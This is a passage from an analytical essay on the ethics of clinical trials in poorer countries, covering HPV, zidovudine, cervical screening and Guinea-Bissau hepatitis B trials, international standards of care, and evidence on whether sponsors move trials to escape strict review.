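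Both products were already licensed in India, unlike Trovan in Kano or Halford's vaccine. PATH wanted to learn how best to deliver them, so it described the work as a demonstration project rather than a clinical trial. It said that ethics committees and the Indian authorities had approved the project. Critics replied that it was research on children and needed the same protections as a trial.

More than 20,000 girls aged 10 to 14 received at least one dose. Many came from poor or tribal families, and some lived in school hostels away from their parents. The government suspended the project in April 2010 after health activists raised concerns and seven of the girls were reported to have died.

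A government inquiry concluded that the vaccines were very unlikely to have caused the deaths. One girl had drowned, for example, and another had died of a snake bite. In any group of more than 20,000 children, a few will probably die over several months whatever vaccine they receive. But the inquiry found serious faults in how staff obtained consent and monitored side effects. A parliamentary committee reported in 2013 that hostel wardens had signed 2,763 of the 9,543 consent forms it considered from Andhra Pradesh. A warden's agreement is not a good substitute for that of a girl's parents, even though the warden may be responsible for her daily care.

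The parliamentary committee also accused PATH of serving the commercial interests of the vaccine makers. PATH denied this and said its only aim was to prevent cervical cancer. The evidence of poor consent is much stronger than the evidence for the committee's claim about motives.

The HPV project was one of several controversies to reach India's Supreme Court. In February 2012 Swasthya Adhikar Manch, a health rights group, filed a petition alleging that doctors had enrolled poor patients in drug trials without proper consent. The government told the court that 2,644 participants had died in trials between 2005 and 2012, and attributed 80 of these deaths to the trials themselves. Newspapers often quoted the larger number, but many trial participants are already seriously ill, so most of those who died may have died of their disease. The smaller number may be too low, since it depends on how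 carefully investigators and sponsors examined each death.

### Consent in Indian trials now

India tightened its rules after the Supreme Court intervened in 2013. Ethics committees must now register with the national regulator, injured participants have a right to compensation, and investigators must record the consent of vulnerable participants on video. *India's clinical trials landscape* (Shankar and Phadke, 2026) reports that contract research organisations have also had to register and answer directly to the regulator since April 2025.

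Practice seems to lag behind these rules. Bahri's 2026 article *India wants 1,000 new clinical trial sites* describes a woman with chronic hepatitis B waiting for an appointment at a Delhi hospital. A stranger asked her to give a blood sample and sign a consent form for a trial. She asked for details of the study and refused when nobody explained it. Amulya Nidhi of Swasthya Adhikar Manch told Bahri that investigators are not making the required video recordings, and that many participants do not know a trial drug could harm them.

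These accounts come from one patient and one campaigner, so they can't show how common poor consent is. Bahri also cites studies in which 60 to 75% of people were insufficiently informed, but these studies covered groups such as rural adolescents and adults with high blood pressure, and appear to measure general knowledge of health. A better study would ask people who had recently joined trials what they thought they had agreed to.

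The evidence about money is firmer. In April 2025 Swasthya Adhikar Manch told the Supreme Court of alleged misconduct at Sheth VS General Hospital, a public hospital in Ahmedabad. A preliminary report by the city authorities confirmed financial irregularities in 58 trials with more than 500 patients. It found that about 15 doctors had diverted 18.7 million rupees to their own accounts over four years. The hospital dismissed eight doctors and suspended another. A member of the city's team said the parts of the trial agreements concerning patients were in order. However, a correct agreement doesn't prove that a doctor explained the trial properly.

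A private ethics committee from outside the hospital oversaw these trials. A city official reportedly said the national regulator's team could not recall any routine inspections there in the previous four years. India plans to add 1,000 accredited trial sites, which will need many more inspectors if such gaps are common.

Injured participants may also struggle to get help. In August 2025 a man in a heart drug trial in Hyderabad complained of severe chest pain, a few days after another participant with similar symptoms had died. He alleges that the company running the trial threatened him, gave him 500 rupees and sent him to a government hospital.

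### What failed in each case

The main failure in Kano was that no ethics committee reviewed the trial. Consent probably failed too, although poor records make it impossible to know what most parents were told. Halford avoided approval altogether. His participants at least knew that the vaccine was experimental, but nobody independent checked what he told them about its risks. The HPV project had official approval, and its clearest failure was in consent.

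Inspection did little to protect participants in any of these cases. Journalists exposed the trials in Kano and St Kitts after they had ended, and activists drew attention to the HPV project. Idris Mohammed, who led the government's response to the epidemic in Kano, tried to stop the trial there but only interrupted it briefly. Pfizer resumed it with the state government's permission and says that the federal health ministry later condemned his action. More FDA inspectors would probably not have prevented the St Kitts trial, because Halford had filed nothing from which they could have learned of it.

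The families in Kano waited a long time for redress, even though they had lawyers, newspaper coverage and the support of a state government. Most participants in trials abroad have none of these. India's compensation rules should make claims easier, but only for people who know they are in a trial.

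## Is a trial wrong if it would be refused at home but may help people where it is done?

The trials in Kano and St Kitts are fairly easy to condemn because no ethics committee had approved them. A trial is harder to judge when a committee in the host country approves it and it may help people there, but a committee in the sponsor's country would refuse it.

The disagreement is usually about the standard of care, the treatment that researchers owe to the comparison group. Suppose a proven drug is routine in the sponsor's country but unaffordable in the host country. An ethics committee in the sponsor's country would insist that the comparison group receive the drug. In the host country, the sponsor can give the group a placebo and point out that these patients would not have had the drug anyway.

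### Zidovudine and mother-to-child transmission of HIV

This debate intensified in the 1990s over placebo-controlled trials of the HIV drug zidovudine (AZT), as Marouf and Esplin recount in *Setting a Minimum Standard of Care in Clinical Trials* (2015). In 1994 American and French researchers had reported that zidovudine cut the risk of a pregnant woman passing HIV to her baby by about two-thirds, from 25.5% with a placebo to 8.3%. Women given the drug in their trial, ACTG 076, took pills five times a day from as early as the 14th week of pregnancy, received it through a drip during labour and then gave it to their babies for six weeks.

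Most poor countries could not use this regimen. The drug alone cost about $800 per mother and baby, many women first saw a midwife late in pregnancy, and few maternity wards could give the intravenous drips. The women in ACTG 076 had also avoided breastfeeding, which can transmit HIV but is often safer than formula made with dirty water. Researchers therefore began testing shorter and cheaper treatments in Africa, Thailand and the Caribbean, usually with a comparison group that received no HIV drug.

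Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, called these trials unethical in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1997. In 15 of the 16 trials they counted in developing countries, some or all of the women received no HIV drugs. The US government paid for nine of the 15. In two similar trials in the United States, every woman could have the drugs. Lurie and Wolfe argued that researchers already knew zidovudine worked, so they should compare a short course with a longer one to find out how much the treatment could safely be shortened.

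Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the two US agencies paying for the trials, replied in the same journal. They argued that health ministries needed to know whether a short course was better than nothing in their own hospitals. If 18% of babies caught HIV after a short course and 10% after the full one, a ministry that could afford only the short course would still not know whether to buy it, because the rate without treatment varied widely between places. Varmus and Satcher also stressed that scientists in the host countries supported the trials.

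A placebo trial also gives an answer sooner because it needs fewer women. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in transmission from 25% to 12.5%, researchers need about 150 women in each group. To show that a short course is at most 3 percentage points worse than a full course with 8% transmission, they need almost 1,300 in each group.

Both designs worked in Thailand. A placebo-controlled trial with 397 women showed in early 1998 that a few weeks of zidovudine halved transmission, from 18.9% to 9.4%. Researchers soon stopped using placebos in similar trials. In another Thai trial, Marc Lallemant and colleagues gave zidovudine to all 1,437 women and varied how long they took it. In an early analysis, transmission was 10.5% with the shortest course and 4.1% with the longest, so the researchers dropped the shortest.

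Lurie and Wolfe were therefore right that researchers could learn something useful without a placebo, at least in hospitals that could deliver the longer courses. But Lallemant and colleagues did not publish until 2000, and perhaps a thousand or more babies a day were catching HIV in the meantime. Using a placebo gave a quicker answer, but it led to about 19 more infections in the smaller trial alone, where 37 babies in the placebo group caught HIV, compared with 18 in the zidovudine group.

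### Cervical screening in India

From the late 1990s, researchers in India tested whether cheap screening could reduce deaths from cervical cancer. An ethics committee in a rich country would almost certainly have refused a trial with an unscreened group, because women there had been getting regular smear tests for decades. India had no national screening programme and too few laboratories to read smears. Instead of taking a smear, a health worker can dab vinegar on the cervix and look for patches that turn white, or a laboratory can test for HPV.

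Sankaranarayanan and colleagues published the results from Dindigul in 2007 and from Osmanabad in 2009. Shastri and colleagues published those from Mumbai in 2014. The Gates Foundation paid for the first two trials and the US National Cancer Institute for the one in Mumbai.

| Trial | Women offered screening | Deaths from cervical cancer | Women not offered screening | Deaths from cervical cancer | Estimated reduction in death rate |
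|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dindigul, vinegar test | 49,311 | 83 | 30,958 | 92 | 35% |
| Osmanabad, HPV test | 34,126 | 34 | 31,488 | 64 | 48% |
| Mumbai, vinegar test | 75,360 | 67 | 76,178 | 98 | 31% |

Eric Suba, an American pathologist, led the criticism of these trials. He pointed out that 254 of the 138,624 women in the unscreened groups had died of cervical cancer. If screening had reduced deaths in these groups by the percentages in the table, about 90 of the 254 would have lived.

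Suba argued that decades of experience had already shown that smear tests prevent deaths, so the researchers could have compared the new tests with smears. The researchers said in their defence that Indian women ordinarily had no screening and that nobody knew whether any method would work in Indian villages. The results from Osmanabad partly support them, because neither the women offered a smear nor those offered the vinegar test had significantly fewer deaths than the unscreened women. But the HPV group had clearly fewer deaths than the smear group (34 against 54, in groups of similar size), so a trial without an unscreened group could have identified the best test.

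The Mumbai trial is the hardest to defend. After the 2007 results from Dindigul, its researchers had good evidence that the vinegar test saved lives, but they continued to follow their unscreened group. After a complaint from Suba, the US Office for Human Research Protections also criticised the information given to women in Mumbai.

The trials did influence policy. India adopted guidelines for screening with the vinegar test in 2016, and the World Health Organization (WHO) now prefers HPV testing. But in India's national health survey of 2019 to 2021, only about 2% of women aged 30 to 49 had ever had cervical screening. The women in the unscreened groups took a risk for a programme that has so far reached few women like them.

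### The hepatitis B vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau

Hepatitis B is a liver infection that mothers can pass to their babies during childbirth. A vaccine dose at birth prevents 70 to 95% of these infections, according to WHO's *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau*. About 90% of newborns who catch the virus become lifelong carriers. According to CIDRAP's *Guinea-Bissau officials stop CDC-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial*, 15 to 25% of babies with chronic infection go on to die prematurely of liver cancer or liver failure.

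Guinea-Bissau, a poor country in West Africa, gives the first dose at six weeks. In 2024 its government decided to add a dose at birth, with a target date of 2028. The Bandim Health Project, a collaboration between the University of Southern Denmark and Guinea-Bissau's health ministry, wanted to run a trial before the change. Its researchers have long argued that vaccines can affect a child's general health as well as protect against the disease they target.

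Bandim Health Project's *The broader health effects of Hepatitis B vaccination at birth* (2026), the trial's protocol, describes a study of at least 14,500 newborns. All would receive the usual tuberculosis and polio vaccines at birth and the hepatitis B vaccine from six weeks. Half, chosen at random, would also receive a hepatitis B dose in their first week. Researchers would mainly compare the two groups' deaths and hospital admissions for infection during the first six weeks. They would also look for eczema up to age two and test the development of 500 children at five.

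In December 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) awarded the project $1.6 million. Associated Press' *US awards no-bid contract to Denmark scientists studying hepatitis B vaccine* reported that the agency had not invited competing proposals and that the award had not gone through the customary ethics review. One of the trial's leaders, Christine Stabell Benn, was also a consultant to the American committee that had just voted to stop recommending the birth dose for all newborns. In Bandim Health Project's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2026), the researchers deny any link and say that they had the idea in 2024 and received their first funding, from a private foundation, in June 2025.

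WHO objected that the trial would withhold a proven vaccine without credible evidence of a danger to investigate. The protocol's evidence of harm to general health came mainly from two observational studies in West Africa of doses given later in infancy. WHO also thought the results would be unreliable because there was no placebo. A mother who knew her baby had missed the vaccine might be quicker or slower to take the child to hospital. A critique from the University of Washington pointed out that the cancers the vaccine prevents appear decades later, so the trial would look for early harms without measuring the main benefit.

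The researchers' question did matter, however. They expected 1.4% of babies to die within six weeks. If the birth dose raised that rate by a quarter, it would kill 35 babies in every 10,000, probably more than it would save from liver disease. But there was little reason to expect such an increase, since more than 115 countries include the birth dose in their schedules and doctors have used it for over thirty years.

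The researchers' main defence was that no child would receive fewer vaccines than under national policy and that half would receive an extra one (Bandim Health Project, *Ethical questions about the planned hepatitis B birth dose trial*). Staff would also provide the tuberculosis and polio vaccines at weekends, when babies often missed them. The project's *Hepatitis B Birth claim corrections table* (2026) adds that no universal rule requires a trial to provide treatments that national policy does not yet include. According to the protocol, only 15 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region had introduced the birth dose.

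### What Guinea-Bissau decided

The national ethics committee approved the trial on 5 November 2025. In January 2026, after an international outcry, the government suspended it and asked for help from the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention. In February, the foreign minister told Reuters that the trial was "not going to happen, period."

The trial nearly went ahead anyway. The University of Southern Denmark's ethics committee voted to approve it on 30 September, and six of the committee's 15 members resigned in protest, according to Africanews' *La Guinée-Bissau renonce à un essai clinique dangereux pour les nourrissons* (2026). The Guardian then reported that officials in Guinea-Bissau had also approved it, according to Africanews' *Controversial US-backed hepatitis B vaccine trial to move forward in Guinea-Bissau* (2026). The university also said that the relevant authorities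 in Guinea-Bissau had approved a revised protocol.

The health minister, Quinhin Nantote, denied this. He said the suspension was still in force and that he had learned of the plan from the media, according to a BBC report reprinted as Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026). In mid-October police raided the project's premises and seized vaccine, according to an Al Jazeera article reprinted as Dominican Republic Post's *Why Guinea-Bissau halted a controversial hepatitis vaccine trial for babies* (2026). By 22 October the lead researcher, Frederik Schaltz-Buchholzer, had said the trial would not proceed, according to EconoTimes' *Researcher Says Guinea-Bissau Newborn Hepatitis B Trial Will Not Proceed* (2026).

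A university dean quoted in Head Topics' *Guinea-Bissau Cancels US-Funded Hepatitis B Vaccine Trial Over Ethics* said the researchers never enrolled a baby. The government is now considering introducing the birth dose in early 2027, about a year earlier than planned.

### One worldwide standard

Critics of all these trials often rely on a simple argument:

1. Researchers owe every participant in a comparison group the best proven treatment.
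2. What they owe a participant does not depend on where that person lives.
3. Therefore they may not use a placebo, or no treatment, if a proven treatment exists anywhere.

The second premise is attractive because a baby in Bissau matters as much as one in Copenhagen. The first is more doubtful, because a treatment proven in one place may be unproven or impossible to deliver in another. Nobody had tested the full zidovudine regimen in women who breastfed, and a village clinic could not have provided it. Taken literally, the argument would also rule out research on cheap treatments for people who can't get expensive ones. For example, researchers testing a new pill for heart attacks in rural Malawi would first have to provide the emergency surgery available in London.

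This objection is weak against the critics of the trial in Guinea-Bissau, because the vaccine costs well under a dollar a dose and the researchers already planned to buy thousands of doses and give them at the same hospitals.

### The local standard

The opposing view is that researchers owe participants only the care they would receive without the trial, so if they would receive none, the comparison group may receive none. Researchers can then study the choices that a health ministry faces, such as whether a short course of zidovudine is better than no drug.

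But "local standard" can mean either the care that patients in the country usually get or the care that the country's own doctors and health officials believe they should get. Guinea-Bissau's babies did not get a birth dose, but the government had already decided that they should, which WHO saw as a further reason not to withhold the vaccine. Under the second meaning, the trial fell below the local standard.

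One problem with the first meaning is that the less a government spends on health, the less researchers owe its citizens. Marouf and Esplin note another objection, that drug companies largely determine the local standard by what they charge. In 1998, soon after the Thai results, the maker of zidovudine offered poorer countries a large discount on the drug for use in pregnancy. A company that can lower its price should not be able to cite that price as a reason for using a placebo.

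### Whether anyone is worse off

A related argument is that a trial wrongs nobody if it leaves nobody worse off than they would have been without it. The researchers in Guinea-Bissau made this argument in Bandim Health Project's *Response to WHO Statement* (2026), saying that fewer babies would face infection from their mothers with the trial than without it.

A rough calculation shows why both sides could claim to be right. The researchers estimated that about 15% of mothers carried the virus. Suppose that 10% of their babies would catch it without a birth dose (the true figure may be higher or lower), and that the dose prevents 72% of these infections, the figure from a review cited in the protocol. For 14,500 babies, the results are:

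| What happens | Babies given the birth dose | Babies infected by their mothers |
|---|---|---|
| No trial and no birth dose | 0 | about 220 |
| The planned trial | 7,250 | about 140 |
| Birth dose for everyone | 14,500 | about 60 |

The trial prevents about 80 infections compared with doing nothing, but the researchers could have prevented about 80 more by vaccinating everyone. Based on figures from WHO and CIDRAP, those additional infections might lead to 10 to 20 early deaths.

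The argument therefore depends on comparing the trial with no trial. That is the right way to judge whether the researchers would cause harm, but people can also act wrongly by failing to prevent harm. A doctor might arrive in a village where snakes have bitten twenty people, carrying enough antidote for all of them, then treat ten and watch the other ten to learn how the venom works. She would leave nobody worse off than if she had stayed at home, but she would still have seriously wronged the ten she didn't treat. Once researchers have accepted responsibility for a participant and have the remedy at hand, they need a strong reason to withhold it.

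A trial may also delay better care. The protocol allowed enrolment to continue until the ministry introduced the birth dose or 25,000 babies had joined. There is no evidence that the researchers wanted a delay, but an official might well have waited for their results.

### Exploitation that benefits both sides

Some philosophers, notably Alan Wertheimer, argue that a person can exploit someone who consents to a deal and gains from it. If a driver is stranded in a snowstorm and the only tow operator for miles charges €5,000, both benefit, but the price is unfair because the driver has no alternative. By the same argument, trial sponsors take unfair advantage of people who can get medical care only by joining a study.

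Defenders of such a trial usually reply that the sponsor could have chosen not to run it, which would have wronged nobody. It seems odd that running the trial could be worse than running none when everyone involved prefers the trial. If a government bans it, the participants lose whatever they would have gained.

This reply is a good reason to be careful about bans, but it does not show that the terms are fair. In 2001 Discovery Laboratories, an American company, planned to test a lung drug for premature babies in Latin America. Half of the babies would have received a placebo, although doctors in rich countries already had similar drugs that saved lives. The company would have improved the hospitals' care, so every baby might have benefited. But it was developing the drug mainly for rich markets, and it chose hospitals where the existing drugs were unavailable. After Public Citizen protested,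 the company changed the design, so the criticism led to better terms, as one would hope if the terms were the problem.

The charge of exploitation is weaker against the zidovudine trials. The short course was of little use to rich countries, which already had a better treatment, and the host countries stood to gain most from the results. The benefits were more mixed in Guinea-Bissau, where the results might have been useful to other African governments but also to American officials who wanted to justify their own change of policy.

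### The host country's right to decide

Defenders of disputed trials often say that outsiders should not overrule the host country. They argue that its officials know its health problems, its citizens will live with the results, and foreigners who block a trial in the name of protection can be paternalistic. Edward Mbidde, who chaired a Ugandan AIDS research committee, defended the trials in his country by saying that Ugandans were conducting them for the benefit of Ugandans.

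The argument requires a clear decision by someone entitled to make it. In Guinea-Bissau, an ethics committee approved the trial, but the government rejected it. The army also seized power three weeks after the committee's approval, so it is debatable how far either decision represented the public. The Bandim researchers had argued that national authorities should determine which study designs suited their country. By that standard, the researchers needed the government's consent to resume the trial.

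A government's right to refuse a foreign trial is also easier to defend than a right to approve any trial it likes. It can refuse for almost any reason, much as a person can decline to join a trial. But it can't consent on behalf of a newborn's family, and its approval doesn't make a dangerous trial safe. Officials may also approve a trial because they want the money or the prestige. Host approval is necessary for a trial to be acceptable, but it is not enough.

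### What the Declaration of Helsinki requires

The Declaration of Helsinki is the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for research on people. It is not a law, though many national rules refer to it. The association adopted the current version in October 2024.

Under the Declaration, researchers must normally test a new treatment against the best proven one. They may use a placebo, no treatment or a less effective treatment only if no proven treatment exists, or if there are compelling scientific reasons for the design and missing the best proven treatment will not add to participants' risk of serious or irreversible harm.

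The Declaration still does not say whether "best proven" means best in the world or best available locally, and the Bandim researchers relied on this ambiguity. However, the Declaration does not allow national rules to weaken its protections, which makes a purely local reading difficult. The condition about harm is also clear, since chronic hepatitis B, HIV and cervical cancer are all serious and often irreversible. On a strict reading, all the trials with untreated groups described above would break the current rule, including the zidovudine trials that gave a quick and useful answer. They would comply with it only if "best proven" means "best available locally".

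The Declaration also requires that research with people in particularly vulnerable situations respond to their health needs, and that they stand to benefit from the results. Before a trial begins, sponsors must arrange for participants to keep receiving a treatment that works, unless an ethics committee approves an exception. Ethics committees in both the sponsor's country and the host country must approve international research. The January 2026 protocol for Guinea-Bissau stated that the trial would follow the Declaration but named only the Guinean committee's approval. The university's committee did not vote until September. The dean said that Danish law did not require an independent review and that Denmark's official ethics committees could not carry one out.

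Marouf and Esplin propose a more concrete minimum. Sponsors would have to give comparison groups any drug on WHO's list of essential medicines, and pay for it if necessary. The list includes the hepatitis B vaccine but had no HIV drugs in the 1990s, so this rule would not have covered the zidovudine trials. Marouf and Esplin would therefore also ban placebos wherever a treatable illness can cause death or serious harm.

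### Strict rules may drive useful trials away

*Regulating international clinical research* (Aguilera, DeGrazia and Rid, 2020) describes a trade-off that governments in poorer countries can face. Strict rules protect participants, but a sponsor may respond by moving the trial elsewhere, and the population then loses any benefits the trial would have brought.

Suppose a country requires trial sponsors to give participants the new drug for life. One company accepts, and its 300 patients are much better protected. Another company, with a promising malaria drug, moves its trial to a neighbouring country with no such rule. Its patients have less protection, and the first country loses the trial, the training for its doctors and perhaps early access to the drug. The loss is greater in regions that already host few trials, such as most of Africa.

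It is hard to know how often this happens. Marouf and Esplin argue that sponsors move to countries with weaker regulation, citing a 93% fall in trials in India after the government tightened its rules. The fall alone does not show where the trials went or whether India's patients lost anything valuable, since a country loses little if a badly designed trial leaves.

The trade-off is also less severe for some rules than for others. Honest consent and competent local review cost little compared with a large trial, and a country is probably better off without a sponsor that would leave to avoid them. Lifelong treatment or unlimited liability is much more expensive. Countries can reduce the pressure to weaken their rules by agreeing on the same minimum standards, because a sponsor then gains less by moving to a neighbouring country.

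### A test for double standards

The TRUST Code rejects double standards in research, but a difference in design is not always a double standard. A useful test is to describe the participants' circumstances without naming the country, and to assume that the sponsor will supply any proven care it can practically deliver. A committee can then ask:

1. Would it accept this design at home for people in the same circumstances?
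2. Is there a safer design that would still answer the question?
3. Will the people who bear the risk, or others like them, probably benefit from the answer?

The trial applies a double standard if the answer to the first or third question is no, or if the answer to the second is yes. Poverty can be a good reason to study a cheaper treatment, but not to withhold something the researchers could easily provide.

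Whether a placebo was justified in the zidovudine trials depends on the place. In a rural clinic where women arrived late in pregnancy and breastfed, staff could not have delivered the full regimen, and the result would have been directly useful. The case for a placebo there was serious, even though the current Declaration would probably forbid it. In Thai hospitals, Lallemant and colleagues showed that a safer design was possible, so the placebo is much harder to justify. The Indian screening trials do well on the first question at the start, when nobody knew which test would work in villages, but the answer changed for Mumbai after 2007. They do poorly on the third question because so few Indian women have been screened since.

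The trial in Guinea-Bissau fails on the second question. Researchers could have tested mothers for hepatitis B, vaccinated the babies of those who carried the virus and randomised only the rest. This would have removed most of the risk and still let them study the question about general health. It would also have been much closer to practice in Denmark, which screens pregnant women and vaccinates the babies of carriers at birth.

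The Bandim researchers considered screening but worried about identifying infected women in a country that could not guarantee them treatment. That is a real problem, but the protocol already included a separate survey that would test about 250 mothers with a finger prick and offer the vaccine to the babies of any who tested positive. Since the researchers planned to do this for about 250 families, they needed a better reason not to do it for all 14,500.

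## Do sponsors move trials because review is weaker?

Weak review has drawn some sponsors abroad, but there is little evidence that it explains much of the movement of trials. Sponsors have other good reasons to go, and the best studies give more weight to a country's scientific strength and the size of its drug market. Faster review also seems to attract trials. However, hardly anyone has measured how well review protects participants in different countries, so the statistics can't show how often sponsors seek a less demanding committee. If drug companies rarely choose a country for its weak review, their record gives little reason to expect AI developers to do so.

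### Rival explanations

A company can have several reasons to move a trial abroad. Suppose it moves a diabetes trial from Germany to India. Nurses' wages are lower there, more patients have never taken a diabetes drug, and the company hopes to sell its drug in India later. The ethics committee may also ask fewer questions. The trial's registry entry would look the same whichever reason was decisive.

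The explanations do predict different patterns across many trials:

| Possible reason | What the data should show if it matters |
|---|---|
| Lower costs | Large, expensive phase 3 trials move most, and to the cheapest countries |
| Speed | Trials increase where waiting times fall, even if the rules stay as strict |
| Untreated patients | Trials go where few patients have taken existing drugs for the disease |
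| Local market | Trials increase for the diseases whose drugs sell best in that country |
| Scientific capacity | Trials go to countries with strong research and good hospitals |
| Weaker review | Trials that a home committee refused, or would refuse, appear in countries that ask for less |

The best evidence would come from companies' files, which might show which countries a company considered, why it rejected some, and whether any committee had turned the trial down. But Yom-Tov and Ofran (2022), in *Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California*, point out that the public has no access to the reasons for these decisions. Trial registries don't list refusals either.

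The next best evidence would come from a change in the law that made a country's review stricter but no slower, while its costs and drug market stayed the same. Researchers could then track where sponsors took their next trials. But real reforms usually change several things at once, which makes the effect of stricter review hard to isolate.

### Fast review and weak review

The speed of review is the time between an application and a decision. Its strictness is what reviewers demand before they allow a trial, and how often they refuse. Researchers mostly study speed because data on waiting times are easier to find than data on strictness, but a long wait is weak evidence that a review protects participants.

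Waiting time can be a misleading measure of how strictly an ethics committee reviews trials. A committee with two part-time members and 200 applications might take five months to reach a protocol, then approve it after a ten-minute discussion. A committee in another country with full-time staff might read the same protocol within three weeks and tell the company to halve the starting dose. A sponsor that chose the second committee would get a quicker decision and better protection for its volunteers, but a researcher who judged strictness by waiting time would wrongly conclude that the sponsor had sought weaker review.

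China's drug regulator made its reviews faster and, in some respects, stricter through changes that began in 2015. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Regulation for Innovation* that it received 8,868 applications in 2014, completed 5,261 and ended the year with a backlog of 18,597. From 2015 it charged higher fees and used the money to hire more reviewers, going from about 70 to about 800 by 2018. It also published its criteria and raised the penalties for falsified data.

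Faster review can also mean weaker protection for participants. A reviewer with a tight deadline may miss a danger in the animal data, and if a trial can begin when the regulator doesn't respond, protection depends on how good the regulator's staff are. Researchers therefore need to measure speed and strictness separately. They could send the same set of protocols, some with a deliberate flaw such as an unsafe starting dose, to committees in many countries and record how long each committee took and whether it noticed the flaws. None of the studies below uses such a measure.

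### Science, costs and patents

*The changing geography of clinical research* (Haeussler and Rake, 2017) is the widest comparison of countries. Haeussler and Rake used about 122,000 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov that began between 2002 and 2012 to study why some "nontraditional" countries hosted more trials than others. Nontraditional countries are those outside North America, western Europe, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. A trial in four countries counted as a quarter of a trial for each. They compared each country's yearly total with its scientific publications, general price level, population, income and health spending.

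Countries that published more science hosted more trials in every phase. Contrary to expectation, countries with higher prices also hosted more trials overall, though prices had no clear relationship with the number of company-sponsored trials. Larger and richer countries hosted more company-sponsored phase 3 trials, which fits the idea that companies test drugs where they hope to sell them. The results were similar for trials with sponsors from traditional research countries, so local universities' own studies probably don't explain the results.

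Phase 3 trials' share of the total fell from about 29% to 19% in China, from about 50% to 16% in South Korea, and from about 28% to 20% in India, where phase 1 trials rose from 2% to over 23%. Phase 3 trials are the most expensive, so one would expect their share to have grown if sponsors had moved mainly to save money.

This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The starting percentages for India and South Korea are based on only about nine trials in India in 2002 and fewer than eleven in South Korea. The price measure is also crude because it covers the whole economy rather than what hospitals charge per patient. Costs may matter more in China today. *China's Next Leap in Biopharma Innovation* (2026), by the consultancy BCG, puts the cost of discovering a drug there at 20 to 30% of the American level and says that trials recruit patients quickly.

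Haeussler and Rake had no measure of how strict review was, so they could not test whether weak review attracts trials. Their results are still some evidence against weak review as a main cause, because the countries with the least science probably have some of the weakest committees and yet host few trials. But phase 1 trials may have grown in India either because hospitals there became good enough to run them or because sponsors found it easier to get permission for risky early tests.

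Patents are another possible cause. *The strength of pharmaceutical IPRs vis-à-vis foreign direct investment in clinical research* (2011) found that multinational companies run more trials in countries that protect drug patents better. These countries also tend to be richer and have better hospitals, so the effect of patents is hard to isolate.

### China's growth: insurance or faster review?

China's rise is the largest recent change in where trials take place, and economists disagree about how much review contributed to it. Barwick, Xia and Xia (2026) argue in *From Free Rider to Innovator* that health insurance was the main cause. Until 2016, China's public insurance covered mostly cheap generic drugs. The government then began negotiating with makers of new drugs, offering coverage in exchange for lower prices. Prices fell by roughly half, but sales volumes rose so much that a covered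 drug's revenue doubled on average. For cancer drugs, revenue rose by 500%.

Barwick and colleagues compared 332 categories of disease. Trials increased most for diseases with many newly covered drugs, such as lung and liver cancer, and did not increase after 2015 for diseases with none. The comparison helps separate the effect of drug coverage from that of a general improvement in Chinese science or hospitals, which should have increased trials for both groups.

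Stanford SCCEI's *China Is Now a Global Drug Innovation Powerhouse*, a summary of the research, reports 1,004 more cancer trials in 2024 than in 2016. Barwick and colleagues attribute 439 of these additional trials (about 43%) to the insurance reform and 24% to growing scientific knowledge and researchers returning from the United States. Faster review, international standards and industrial subsidies together explain less than 1%, and about a third of the increase is unexplained.

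Most of China's growth in clinical trials was not offshoring. Chinese firms account for 88% of the increase in companies' trials since 2015, while multinationals' activity stayed fairly flat, according to *How China became a global pharmaceutical powerhouse* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026).

The 43% estimate is uncertain. In *Discussion of "From Free Rider to Innovator"*, Ederer (2026) praises the research but notes that other reforms happened at about the same time. He asks for margins of uncertainty and a comparison of diseases whose review backlogs changed similarly but whose insurance coverage changed differently. He also questions whether the separate effects can be added up. For example, a company might test a lung cancer drug only if it expects insurance to cover the drug and doesn't have to wait three years for permission. If the trial happens only because both conditions are met, there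 is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

Jia and colleagues give faster review a much larger role. They compared 109 drug categories before and after the 2015 reform, because waiting times fell much more for some than for others. A 227-day drop in waiting time went with 68% more approvals to start trials between 2018 and 2021. There was no such relationship before the reform. About half of the increase came from companies that were new to the market.

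In contrast, Barwick and colleagues credit the same reform with an 8% rise in trials, and with almost none of the growth in cancer trials. The teams disagree partly because they ask different questions. Jia and colleagues compare types of drug, which does not show how much of the national increase faster review caused. Each team's estimate may also include some of the effect of the other's reform, if the drugs with the largest cuts in waiting time were also the ones that insurers began to cover. A regulator that clears a backlog will also approve more trials for a while, even if companies apply for no more than before.

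The effect of speed is therefore hard to determine. But even the larger estimate is not evidence that companies wanted lax review, because the Chinese regulator became faster by hiring more reviewers.

### Did Europe's data protection law drive trials away?

Yom-Tov and Ofran make the most direct claim that sponsors moved trials to escape rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how organisations collect and use personal data, including medical data. California passed a similar law that year. Yom-Tov and Ofran compared countries with such rules to countries without them, using 249,387 trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov between January 2011 and July 2021.

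They used a method called segmented regression. A researcher fits a straight line to the monthly number of trials before the law, extends it past that date, and compares it with the actual numbers. Suppose a country's monthly total rose from 100 to 160 in the five years before the law, increasing by one trial each month. The line predicts 172 trials for the month one year after the law. If the country starts 190 that month, the gap is 18 trials. The researcher then tests whether gaps like this are larger than chance would usually produce.

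Phase 1 and phase 2 trials rose above the predicted level in countries without the rules, but phase 3 trials did not. The number of companies' trials grew by 18% in these countries and did not change elsewhere. The increase also tended to be larger in countries with lower civil liberties scores (the correlation was −0.48, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). Yom-Tov and Ofran found a similar rise in early trials in a second database, the World Health Organization's, which had 578,910 trials. They suggest this could be evidence of ethics dumping, but admit that they can't prove the law caused the rise.

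Segmented regression can show that a trend changed in 2018, but not why. China was in the group without these rules, and its new insurance coverage was already increasing the number of trials. China also introduced a policy that lets a company begin a trial if the regulator doesn't object within 60 days. Asimov Press' *China's Clinical Trial Boom* dates this policy to 2017, but it took effect in 2018. A trend line fitted mostly to the years before these reforms would predict too few trials afterwards, regardless of Europe's data rules.

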